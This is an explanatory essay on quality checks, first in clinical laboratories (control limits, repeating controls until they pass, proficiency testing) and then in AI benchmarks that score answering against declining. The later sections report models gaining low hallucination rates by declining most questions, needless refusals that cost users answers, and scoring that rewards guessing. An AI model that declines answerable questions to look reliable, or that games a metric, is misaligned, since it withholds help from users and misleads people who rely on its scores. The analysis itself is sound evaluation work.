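An error of 0.5 mmol/L can be dangerous. Definitions of hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, put the threshold between 2.5 and 3.0 mmol/L, so a meter that reads 0.5 too high would show a patient at 2.7 as 3.2, safely above the threshold. With the manufacturer's limits, the meter could pass its control every day despite this error.

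Better limits on the high control would have helped much less. Its SD was about five times as large, and even a 3 SD limit would have caught the 0.5 mmol/L error only 5% of the time. A passing control is therefore weak evidence that results are accurate at concentrations far from its own.

According to Lim and colleagues, manufacturers often set wide ranges to minimise false alarms, and the meter's software doesn't always let a hospital enter its own range. *Duplicate analysis method* describes a similar problem with commercial controls for counting CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The manufacturer's range was wide, and most laboratories using the controls couldn't establish their own because the controls expired too quickly.

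Lim and colleagues also tested a method that needs no control sample. They counted how many of a meter's most recent 200 to 400 patient results were above 6.2 mmol/L, and raised an alarm when the count reached the highest or lowest level seen in the original data. In simulations, this caught every upward shift of 0.5 mmol/L, but only after about 600 to 700 patient results, or roughly two weeks of use. Developers could monitor an AI system's outputs for changes in the same way. But such methods detect a change in bias without measuring the bias itself (Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues, 2022, *Internal quality control*), so a meter that had always read 0.5 mmol/L too high would not trigger an alarm.

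### Repeating the control until it passes

A laboratory can also keep strict limits and cancel the flags afterwards. *Quality Control Practices for Chemistry and Immunochemistry* (Rosenbaum, Flood et al., 2018) surveyed laboratories at 21 large American academic medical centres. When a control failed, 20 of the 21 repeated it and accepted the run if the repeat passed (quoted in Westgard, *Leading Laboratories Lag Behind in QC Practices*, 2018). Sixteen used a 2 SD limit, so many of the failures were probably false alarms.

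One planned repeat is defensible. If a laboratory with a 2 SD limit repeats both controls after a failure and rejects the run only if the second attempt also fails, its false rejection rate drops from 8.9% to 0.8%. It still detects a 2 SD shift 56% of the time, more often than with the three combined rules in a single run, although it sometimes needs twice as many measurements. With three repeats, detection falls to 32%. If staff repeat the controls until they pass, which takes only four attempts on average with a 2 SD shift, detection falls to zero. Westgard QC's *Repeating the control* adds that every series of repeats ends with a passing value, so it's hard to know afterwards whether the earlier failures were real.

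Westgard and Westgard (2011), in *Re-emerging Issues in QC Today*, accept that a strict one-repeat procedure would improve on simple 2 SD rejection but consider it dangerous to condone. They worry that staff will learn to distrust the alarms and eventually treat every failure as false. This seems plausible when only one flag in 13 is real, and it's a good reason to fix the limits instead of relying on repeats.

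The practice is common. Westgard (2025), in *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results*, received more than 1,280 responses to a survey supported by a manufacturer of control materials. Respondents could choose several answers to some questions:

| Practice | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use 2 SD limits for all tests | 59% | 52% |
| Use the manufacturer's ranges | 56% | 46% |
| Use their own mean and SD | 58% | almost 70% |
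| Repeat a failed control | 68% | 75% |
| Keep repeating until it passes | 3.7% | over 5% |
| Have a control failure at least once a day | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Regularly release results despite a failure | over 10% | 6.9% |

The rise in daily failures may be a sign that quality is getting worse, as Sten Westgard, who ran the survey, believes, but the figures don't establish this. A laboratory that runs 20 tests a day, with two controls for each and 2 SD limits, should expect at least one false alarm on 84% of days even if every instrument works perfectly. With 3 SD limits, that falls to about 10% of days. Between the two surveys, laboratories also moved from manufacturers' ranges to their own, and narrower limits would produce more flags from the same instruments. A larger share of respondents also came from the United States in 2025.

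### What must follow a flag

When a control failure suggests that patient results contain clinically significant errors, the international standard ISO 15189 requires the laboratory to reject those results, correct the fault and examine the samples again. It must also evaluate its results since the last successful control. This can be a lot of work, because 58% of the laboratories in the 2025 survey ran controls once a day. If Monday's control passed and Tuesday's failed, the fault could have started at any time in between, and doctors may already have acted on some of those results.

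Giannoli and colleagues recommend first ruling out a problem with the control by testing a freshly prepared one or remeasuring patient samples. If the fault is real, staff work out which tests and concentrations it affects, what caused it and when it began. Then they list the patients whose results could be wrong and remeasure stored samples. A difference of up to 2.8 SD between the old and new results is acceptable, because with only random variation, two measurements of the same sample differ by less than that about 95% of the time. If the difference is larger, the laboratory decides whether it could affect the patient's care. If it could, the laboratory issues a corrected report and contacts the doctor.

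Staff also have to decide whether to include the failed control result when they next calculate the SD. Giannoli and colleagues recommend leaving it out if the instrument was faulty. If the repeat passed and nobody changed anything, the result was part of the method's normal variation and should stay in. A laboratory that deletes every failure without investigating will underestimate the scatter in its results, and its limits will become too narrow.

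Sometimes someone outside the laboratory raises the first alarm. In *Finding and fixing large-scale laboratory errors*, Ford (2013) describes how a physician at the Mayo Clinic asked about a chloride result that didn't make sense, which led to an investigation into a possible large-scale error. If no control has failed, staff must still search back through the released results, but they have no failed check to start from.

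## What does outside testing of a laboratory catch that its own checks miss?

Controls show whether an instrument's performance has changed since last month, but not whether its results were accurate to begin with. Proficiency testing, also called external quality assessment, checks accuracy, as Cuschieri, Fellner and colleagues explain in *Quality assurance in human papillomavirus testing for primary cervical screening* (2023).

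### A round of proficiency testing

An organiser prepares several batches of a material such as serum, divides each batch into vials and sends the same set to every laboratory without revealing the values. Staff measure the samples as they would a patient's and report the results by a deadline. The organiser then scores each result by its distance from a target value.

In a 2012 test round, New York State's public health laboratory checked how well 20 laboratories measured arsenic in blood. According to the Wadsworth Center (2012), the five samples contained between 6.9 and 32.6 µg/L, and a result passed if it was within 6 µg/L or 20% of the target, whichever was greater. Overall, 92% of the results passed, but two laboratories missed the limits on at least two of their five samples. The limits were generous for the sample with the least arsenic, since a laboratory could have reported 12.9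 µg/L instead of 6.9, almost double the target, and still passed.

Many schemes also report a z-score, or standard deviation index:

z = (result − target) / SD

In outside testing, the SD usually measures how widely the laboratories' results scatter. In *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance*, the Iranian laboratory's HDL cholesterol results averaged 4.2% below target, with a z-score of −0.89, which implies an SD of about 4.7% of the target. For a sample with a target of 50 mg/dL, the laboratory would report about 47.9 and the SD would be about 2.36, so z = (47.9 − 50) / 2.36 = −0.89. The scheme accepted anything within 2 SD and rated this performance "excellent". But a man whose true value was 41 mg/dL would get a result of about 39, just below the 40 that doctors commonly treat as the lower limit for men.

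A z-score also depends on how well the other laboratories perform. If their results scattered twice as widely, the same error would score only −0.45. With normally distributed results and a limit of 2 SD, about 5% of laboratories would fail on any given sample. According to CLN, a laboratory medicine magazine, many organisers considered that limit too harsh when American laboratories began to face penalties for failing, and moved to 3 SD.

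### The American rules

The penalties came with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. About 36,000 laboratories had to take part in proficiency testing in January 2020, according to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). Simple "waived" tests are exempt, including those run on many of the portable glucose meters from the previous section, so a meter with a constant error may never undergo outside testing.

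Under the current rules in eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, organisers must send at least five samples at least three times a year for most substances, and a laboratory needs acceptable results on 80% of them. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, can lead to sanctions, although CMS may order only training or technical help the first time. A laboratory that loses its certification for a test must pass two consecutive rounds to regain it.

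Many of the limits became tighter on 1 January 2025, the implementation date that CMS (2023) had announced. Westgard's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing* compares them with the old ones:

| Test | Old limit | Limit since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 10% or 6 mg/dL | 8% or 6 mg/dL |
| Potassium | 0.5 mmol/L | 0.3 mmol/L |
| Triglycerides | 25% | 15% |
| Haemoglobin | 7% | 4% |
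| Lead in blood | 10% or 4 µg/dL | 10% or 2 µg/dL |
| Haemoglobin A1c | None | 8% |

Where the table gives two limits, the wider one applies. The US health department, HHS (2022), explains that a percentage limit can be too strict at low concentrations, where instruments may not be precise enough to meet it or doctors may not need them to be. For glucose, the fixed limit applies below 75 mg/dL.

A laboratory can pass under one limit and fail under a stricter one. The College of American Pathologists, which runs a large testing programme, says it scores haemoglobin A1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) against both the 8% legal limit and its own 6% limit. If the target is 7.0, a result of 7.5 is 7.1% too high, which is within the legal limit but outside the College's.

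The rules are also meant to make the test resemble routine work. The staff who normally do this work must measure the test samples alongside patients' samples, and the same number of times. They may not discuss the results with another laboratory before the deadline or send it the samples, because the score would then partly reflect the other laboratory's work. The Wadsworth Center warns that this restriction applies even if the laboratory normally sends patients' samples elsewhere for confirmation. Penalties can include losing the certificate for at least a year and a two-year ban for the director and owner.

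### Constant errors and short faults

Every measurement combines three things:

result = true value + bias + random error

Bias is a constant error in one direction, while random error varies from one measurement to the next. A laboratory that sets its control limits from its own measurements uses a mean that already includes the bias. When staff subtract this mean from a new control result, the bias cancels out:

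(true value + bias + random error) − (true value + bias) = random error

Suppose a glucose control has a true value of 5.0 mmol/L, but the instrument has read 0.5 too high since the day it arrived. Staff therefore set the mean at 5.5, and new results scatter around it. The laboratory gets no more flags than it would with an unbiased instrument. Staff could find the problem by comparing their mean with the manufacturer's stated value for the control, but only if the accepted range is narrow enough to exclude 5.5.

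Resetting the mean can also hide a slow drift. If an instrument with an SD of 2% drifts upwards by 1% a month and staff reset the mean to the current level each month, the controls' average never moves more than half an SD from it. With two controls and a 3 SD limit, at most about 1.3% of runs are flagged, but after a year every patient's result is about 12% too high.

An outside target is set independently of the laboratory's instrument, so comparing results with it shows the instrument's bias. The next table shows how often a laboratory with a 2% SD would fail a five-sample glucose round at concentrations where the percentage limit applies.

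| Constant bias | Fails under the old 10% limit | Fails under the 8% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| 8% | 18% | 81% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.7% |

The tighter limit makes an 8% bias much easier to detect, but a 5% bias still passes 96% of the time. Staff can often find a smaller bias by checking whether their errors fall in the same direction. CAP Today, the College's magazine, recommends reviewing graphs of three consecutive rounds for bias, shifts and trends. An unbiased laboratory has a one in 16,384 chance of getting all 15 results on the same side of their targets. With a 5% bias and a 2% SD, this would happen about 91% of the time.

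The main drawback of outside testing is that it happens so rarely. If a laboratory measures its test samples on three days a year, a fault that lasts a week has only about a 6% chance of overlapping with one of them. If the controls miss a permanent bias that begins at a random time, it will continue for two months on average before the next round. A laboratory that performs 200 glucose tests a day would release about 12,000 results in that time. The laboratory may then wait weeks for the report. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, mention laboratories that had to measure the next set of samples before they received their scores for the last one.

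| Fault | Internal control | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bias already present when staff set the control mean | Misses it | Catches it if it is large enough |
| Slow drift with frequent resets of the mean | Mostly misses it | Catches it once it is large enough |
| Sudden large shift that lasts a week | Usually catches it within a day or two | Usually misses it |
| Lasting increase in scatter | Catches it if it is large enough | May catch it, but has only five samples to go on |
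| Bias shared by all instruments of one make | Misses it | Catches it only if the target comes from outside that group |
| Blood drawn from the wrong patient | Misses it | Misses it |

### Targets that contain the same error

The best target comes from a reference method, a highly accurate procedure that is independent of the instruments under test. But Plebani (2022), in *Internal quality control and external quality assurance*, puts the number of substances for which schemes can trace their targets to such standards at only 25 to 30. Organisers often use the average of a peer group instead, meaning laboratories with similar instruments and methods. The comparison then becomes:

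result − peer average = (own bias − average bias of the group) + random error

Comparing laboratories within a group doesn't reveal a bias they all share, just as internal control doesn't reveal a single laboratory's bias. Suppose every instrument of one make reads haemoglobin A1c 0.4 percentage points too high. A patient at 6.2% would get a result of 6.6%, above the usual 6.5% threshold for diabetes, but all the laboratories could pass. Peterson and colleagues give haemoglobin A1c and LDL cholesterol as real examples of tests whose methods differed from the reference method, and note that such differences matter most when doctors rely on the results to monitor treatment.

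Organisers use peer groups because test samples often contain processed or freeze-dried material, which some instruments measure differently from fresh blood. A material is commutable if instruments respond to it as they do to patients' samples. Suppose two makes of analyser give the same results on patients' blood, but one reads a processed sample as 100 and the other as 109. With a single target of 100 and an 8% limit, laboratories with the second make would fail even though their patients' results were fine. Separate targets for each make prevent this, but they also hide real differences between the two makes.

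Plebani describes a system that grades schemes from 1 to 6. Schemes graded 1 or 2 use commutable samples with reference values, those graded 3 or 4 use commutable samples without reference values, and those graded 5 or 6 have neither. He advises laboratories to aim for the top two grades and at least avoid the bottom two. Peterson and colleagues suggest supplementing ordinary rounds with small studies of fresh-frozen samples from a single patient, which could show whether two makes of instrument give different results on real blood.

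### Samples that staff recognise

Test samples are usually easy to recognise, because they come in different containers and staff report the results to the organiser instead of a doctor. Peterson and colleagues mention anecdotal reports from before the 1988 law that some laboratories gave test samples to their best analyst or measured them several times and reported the average.

Averaging repeated measurements can greatly improve a laboratory's score. A laboratory whose single measurements have an SD of 8% and no bias would fail about 51% of rounds with an 8% limit. Averaging four measurements halves the SD and cuts the failure rate to about 2%, but patients still get single measurements. Averaging doesn't remove a constant bias, but recalibrating the instrument just before the test might. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) cites anecdotal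 evidence that some laboratories do this and pause their other work.

Disguising test samples as patients' samples can show whether laboratories take more care when they know they are being tested. Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control did this in *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), which studied 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone treatment facilities. The facilities submitted prepared samples as if they came from patients. Depending on the laboratory, error rates ranged from 11% to 94% on samples containing barbiturates and from 0% to 100% on those containing cocaine. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

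By contrast, about 350 drug-screening laboratories were usually 90% to 95% accurate in announced tests, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. But these figures came from volunteers and from different samples, so the disguise may not explain the whole gap. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent both announced and disguised samples to 50 commercial laboratories. They found more apparent false negatives among the disguised samples, but also found blind testing difficult to carry out.

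*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) provides the best comparison. As many as 42 laboratories received portions of the same blood both openly, as test samples, and disguised as patients' samples. Their results were unacceptable for 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, performance on the two kinds of sample differed significantly at 13 of 22 laboratories, and seven passed the open test but scored below 80% on the disguised samples.

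Parsons and colleagues consider most of the differences clinically insignificant, and only two of those seven laboratories had gross discrepancies. Errors in ordinary handling and paperwork could also explain some of the gap. Still, passing the open test was weak evidence that a laboratory would pass in routine work, since almost a third of the laboratories in that phase passed only the open test. The allowed error for lead at low concentrations was also twice as large then as it is now, so the same measurements would produce more failures today.

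Parsons and colleagues suggest that occasional blind tests could discourage special treatment of test samples. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center already adds disguised samples to its casework in six areas, including toxicology and firearms, alongside the announced tests it needs for accreditation. The disguised samples also test the steps before and after the measurement, but staff must make them realistic enough that their colleagues don't notice.

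### Reading the two checks together

Internal control can be quiet, with few flags, or noisy, with many. Combined with a pass or fail in the outside test, this gives four possibilities:

| Internal control | Outside test | Most likely explanation | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Pass | The method is stable and reasonably accurate | Continue, but check whether its errors all go in one direction |
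| Quiet | Fail | Constant bias, control limits that are too wide, or a mistake with the test samples | Rule out a mistake, then check calibration and past patients' results |
| Noisy | Pass | Control limits that are too narrow, or real faults that come and go | Find out how many flags are real before changing the limits |
| Noisy | Fail | An unstable method, possibly with a bias as well | Stop reporting patients' results until it has fixed the method |

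The best combination is a laboratory's own checks flagging few errors and a pass in outside testing. Even then, the laboratory may have a small bias, share an error with its peer group, or have handled the test samples more carefully than routine ones. It can reduce these doubts by choosing a scheme with reference targets and arranging some blind tests.

When a laboratory that flags few errors fails outside testing, staff should first look for simple mistakes. Cherie, Deress and colleagues (2024), in *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services*, studied three Ethiopian hospital laboratories that failed 32.4% of 3,807 test challenges. The odds of failure were 7.5 times as high when a laboratory didn't report results in the appropriate unit, and 3.8 times as high without daily internal control (95% interval 1.4 to 10.3). A laboratory that rarely runs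 controls will flag few errors, no matter how bad its instruments are.

But staff shouldn't assume that the test samples caused the failure. Peterson and colleagues cite a study of repeated failures in which half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem, while only 4.4% of the failures came from the survey's format or materials. In another study of failures, more than half of the laboratories had set wider internal control limits than the manufacturer recommended. If the cause is a constant bias, patients' results may have been wrong for months, and staff must check earlier rounds, calibration records and stored samples to find when it began.

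A laboratory that raises many alarms but passes outside testing may simply be using 2 SD limits, which often give false alarms. In that case it makes few errors, like System A. But if an instrument is faulty on one day in ten and staff measure all five test samples on the same day, the round of testing has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If the laboratory then widens its limits because it passed, it could remove the only check that catches the fault.

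When a laboratory whose own checks often flag errors fails an outside test, the errors it flagged were probably real, but staff may have dismissed the flags or repeated the controls until they passed. The laboratory then has to fix the instrument and also change how staff respond to flags.

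## Is a model that often declines to answer careful or ignorant?

A benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers, shows how often a model declines and how often it is right when it answers. A model may decline often because it could answer few of the questions correctly, because it answers only when its confidence is very high, or both. The usual scores don't always separate these cases.

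### When declining is the better choice

Whether a model should answer depends on what a mistake costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model the cost in advance. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and it loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is:

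c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and otherwise decline. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 points at t = 0.9. The rule is the same as Chow's rule from earlier, with the penalties on a different scale.

Suppose a chatbot is 80% sure that a museum opens on Mondays. At a threshold of t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points on average. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. The chatbot should answer in the first case and decline in the second, although it knows just as much in both. A hospital asking about drug doses would want a high threshold, while someone choosing a film could set it close to zero.

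The rule is only as reliable as the model's confidence. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reports that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. A model that treats an old policy as current will be confident in it, so even a high threshold may not stop the model from answering.

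### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. This amounts to setting the confidence threshold t at 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday gives a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while saying "I don't know" gives none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts.

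OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarises the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table follow from its figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Share of answers that were right | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
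| Points per 100 questions, 1-point penalty | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. Per 100 questions, it attempted 51 more than the other model, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. A penalty of 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half the questions, but it still gave too many wrong answers if each one loses a point. Under that scoring, it would have done better to decline every question and score 0. It could answer few of the questions correctly, so declining half of them doesn't show that it was too cautious.

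Kalai and colleagues doubt that new tests for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) will change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They want the established benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. They argue that if the penalty isn't stated, no single model can be best in general unless it is always right, because each model has to decide when to risk a wrong answer without knowing how many points it would lose.

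### The lowest hallucination rate on the board

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that Jackson and colleagues built at the company Artificial Analysis, has a 1-point penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. It reports accuracy, meaning the share of all questions that a model gets right, and two other figures:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

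The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right. A rate of 11% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 11% of those questions and mostly declined the rest, not that 11% of its answers were wrong.

If a model gave no partly right answers and would have got every declined question wrong, its hallucination rate would be exactly one minus its catch rate. But the model may also decline questions it could have answered correctly, and each of those lowers the rate too. Suppose a model can correctly answer half of 1,000 questions but declines 990 of them at random. It gets about five of the other ten wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 5/995, or 0.5%, even though it is no more likely to decline a question it would get wrong than one it would get right.

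In 2025, Jackson and colleagues considered extreme abstention rare in practice, because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. In May 2026, the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with one billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). By early September, it had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' public leaderboard, at 1%, compared with 12% for the next lowest model.

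It did this by declining the vast majority of questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B* (2026), which reports a net score of −1. A negative score means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones. Allowing for rounding, the two figures imply that it got at most about 1% of all questions right and 1.5% wrong. At least three in five of the answers graded right or wrong were therefore wrong, so anyone who trusted the model's rare answers because of its low hallucination rate would usually have been misled.

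One user read the ranking as a sign of exceptional truthfulness. In a discussion on the site that hosts OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, the user asked whether the ranking was a mistake and offered to add the result to the model's description. The developers replied that it wasn't necessarily a mistake, but that it didn't show top-level knowledge. They said that a small model can get such a rate by often refusing to answer, and that people should read the rate together with the answer rate and accuracy. They had left the result out of their own description for this reason.

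Artificial Analysis reasonably called declining "the more honest posture". Other models of about this size scored between −70 and −89, so they gave false answers to most of the questions. MiniCPM5-1B was ignorant but did much less harm. That may not have taken much judgement, however. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can decline every question in that language, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how sure it is each time. MiniCPM5-1B could have got its figures by declining every question that looked difficult.

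The larger MiniCPM5-2B shows better evidence of judgement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, so about 28% of its attempts were correct. If it had picked those questions at random, it would have got about 28% of the total right by attempting every question. That is unlikely, since Qwen3.5 9B, a model more than three times its size, attempted most of the questions and got only 16% of the total right. MiniCPM5-2B probably chose questions it had a better than average chance of answering correctly.

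### Leading models that decline

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to a version of the benchmark without the questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. If partly right answers are ignored, these two figures are enough to work out the rest:

right − wrong = 0.54

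wrong = 0.11 × (1 − right)

Solving them gives about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined (the total is 101% because of rounding). The next table does the same for other models, leaving out partly right answers. The MiniCPM and Qwen models were tested on the original version and the other two on version 1.1, so small differences between the groups mean little.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answers that were right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
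|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | At most 1% | About 1% | At least 97% | At most 40% | 1% | −1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 71% | 28% | 22% | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | 15% | 19% | 82% | −53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 11% | 54 |

Carbon and MiniCPM5-1B both had low hallucination rates, but Carbon's answers were right 93% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but its hallucination rate was 69% because it rarely declined questions it couldn't answer correctly.

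The choice between Carbon and Fable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For every 100 questions, Fable gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35%. Above that threshold, Carbon is better. Neither the accuracy ranking nor the net score can decide this for every user, because each uses one fixed penalty for wrong answers.

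Google's models now decline to answer much more often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's 39%. That implies it answered about 53% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declined at most 7%. Carbon's share of correct answers was only about six points higher, but its share of wrong answers was 35 points lower. Carbon's gain in knowledge may be larger than six points, since the new version of the benchmark contains fewer easy questions, but most of the improvement in its net score came from giving fewer wrong answers.

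A composite score can hide this distinction again. In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of language models, the Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the score and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of these 15 points. Carbon earns about 10.3 and Fable about 8.4, while a model with Qwen3.5 9B's results would earn only 2.5. The double weight on accuracy keeps a model that always declines from ranking first, but it would still earn about half as many points as Carbon, the top scorer.

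### The curve of error against share answered

A risk–coverage curve shows how a model's error rate on the questions it answers (the risk) changes with the share of questions it answers (the coverage). To draw one, researchers have the model answer every question and give its confidence in each answer. They grade the answers, sort them from most to least confident, and calculate the error rate among the most confident 20%, the most confident 40% and so on.

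The next table gives the curves of three hypothetical models. Each normally answers 40 of 100 questions, gets four of those 40 wrong and declines the other 60.

| Share answered | Knows little, knows its limits | Knows a lot, very cautious | Knows the most, declines at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
| **40% (normal use)** | **10% wrong** | **10% wrong** | **10% wrong** |
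| 60% | 33% wrong | 13% wrong | 10% wrong |
| 80% | 49% wrong | 16% wrong | 10% wrong |
| 100% | 59% wrong | 20% wrong | 10% wrong |

In normal use, all three models have an accuracy of 36%, a net score of 32 and a hallucination rate of 6%, so a leaderboard based on those figures could not distinguish them, but their curves do. The bottom row shows each model's underlying error rate, and therefore how ignorant it is. The fall in error from the bottom row to the top shows how well the model's confidence identifies its mistakes. The third model's error doesn't fall at all, so its abstentions are useless. The row in which a model normally operates shows how cautious it is.

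The curves also show how many questions each developer should have its model answer. With a 1-point penalty, the first model is right to stop at 40%, because answering everything would lower its net score from 32 to −18. The second and third models would raise their scores to 60 and 80 by answering everything.

When a model doesn't give usable confidence figures, comparing its accuracy and error rates across several stated thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, would give a similar curve. A tester could ask the same questions with a penalty of 0, then 1, then 9 for wrong answers. If the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, it should decline more often as the penalty rises, and its remaining answers should be more reliable. If it declines equally often at every penalty, it isn't using the threshold. If it declines more often but its error rate on the questions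 it answers stays the same, it is withholding right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

The curve's main weakness is that it includes answers the model would normally have withheld. A model may put less work into an answer when it is forced to guess than when it chooses to reply, which would make it seem more ignorant than it is. Even so, a buyer can learn far more from tests at two or three thresholds than from a single hallucination rate.

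### The cost of needless refusals

Suppose three models each decline to answer 60 questions. If they had answered, the first would have got 5 right, the second 44 and the third 54. A scoring system that gives every abstention 0 points would give all three models the same score for those refusals.

Declining to answer can lower a model's score more than guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and declining earns 0. An answer at 90% confidence is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, which a model gives up by declining. A guess at 40% confidence loses only 0.2 points on average, so one needless refusal lowers the score as much as four rash guesses. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead, answering at 90% confidence gains nothing on average, and guessing at 40% loses 5 points.

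Gemini 4 Carbon declined 37% of the questions, and it is unclear how many of those it could have answered correctly. If it had answered them all and got 20% right, its net score would have fallen from 54 to about 32. If it had got 70% right, the score would have risen to about 69. Fable attempted about 27 more questions per 100 than Carbon, but its additional right answers amount to only about a third of those extra attempts. This suggests that Carbon was right to be cautious under the benchmark's scoring, but it isn't proof, since the two models may know different things.

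Outside a benchmark, how much a refusal harms a user depends on what they do next. Someone who can check a reliable website in ten seconds loses little. A user with no other source may have to act without the information, and someone who gets too many refusals may switch to a model that always answers.

### Do models act on what they know about their limits?

A model may have some sense of its weaknesses and still fail to decline. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 16 models from eight developers. It first used 5,000 questions in eight subject areas to find each model's weak areas, where its accuracy was below its own median. The models then received two-part tasks, with each part needing a different skill, and could work alone, use a tool or pass the work on. The paper counted a "confident failure" when a model attempted a part in a weak area by itself and got it wrong.

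| What the model had | Confident failures in weak areas |
|---|---|
| No information about its weaknesses | 60.0% |
| Its own test scores | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction on how to use them | 51.4% |
| An outside rule that made the decision for it | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no significant difference. Adding an instruction helped somewhat, and having an outside rule make the decision instead helped most. That rule used the same scores, so the scores contained useful information that the models hadn't acted on.

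The fall to 14.3% overstates the benefit, though. Confident failures include only work that the model attempted alone, so handing off more work lowers the rate whether or not the model could have done that work. The hallucination rate has the same weakness. In Wang's experiment, the model wouldn't have failed 38.7% of the tasks that the rule handed off, so the rule prevented about 1.6 failures for each needless handoff.

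The share of tasks completed successfully is a fairer measure because it includes what happens after a referral. When the recipient got the work right 50.2% of the time, the rule raised overall success from 37.3% to 47.5%. Wang estimates that the gain would be 25.1 percentage points if the recipient were right 80% of the time. Declining is therefore worth more when a competent person or tool can take over, and it might not help at all if the task isn't passed on.

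Most of the 16 models were open, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model. Newer systems may be better at using information about their weaknesses. The experiment also gave models scores for whole subject areas. A low chemistry score doesn't show which chemistry questions a model will get wrong, so a simple rule may have done well partly because it didn't depend on predicting individual errors.

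### Does training in reasoning make models decline less?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction increased abstention but didn't solve the underlying problem.

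OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports the opposite pattern on questions that do have answers. Two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests that the reasoning models may have used their reasoning to recognise what they didn't know.

The two results are compatible because the questions call for different kinds of judgement. On SimpleQA, a model has to notice when it can't recall a fact. If someone asks how long a train journey takes without saying where it starts, the model has to notice that the question lacks the information needed to answer it. A model trained only on problems that have a solution may learn to assume a starting station and calculate a time.

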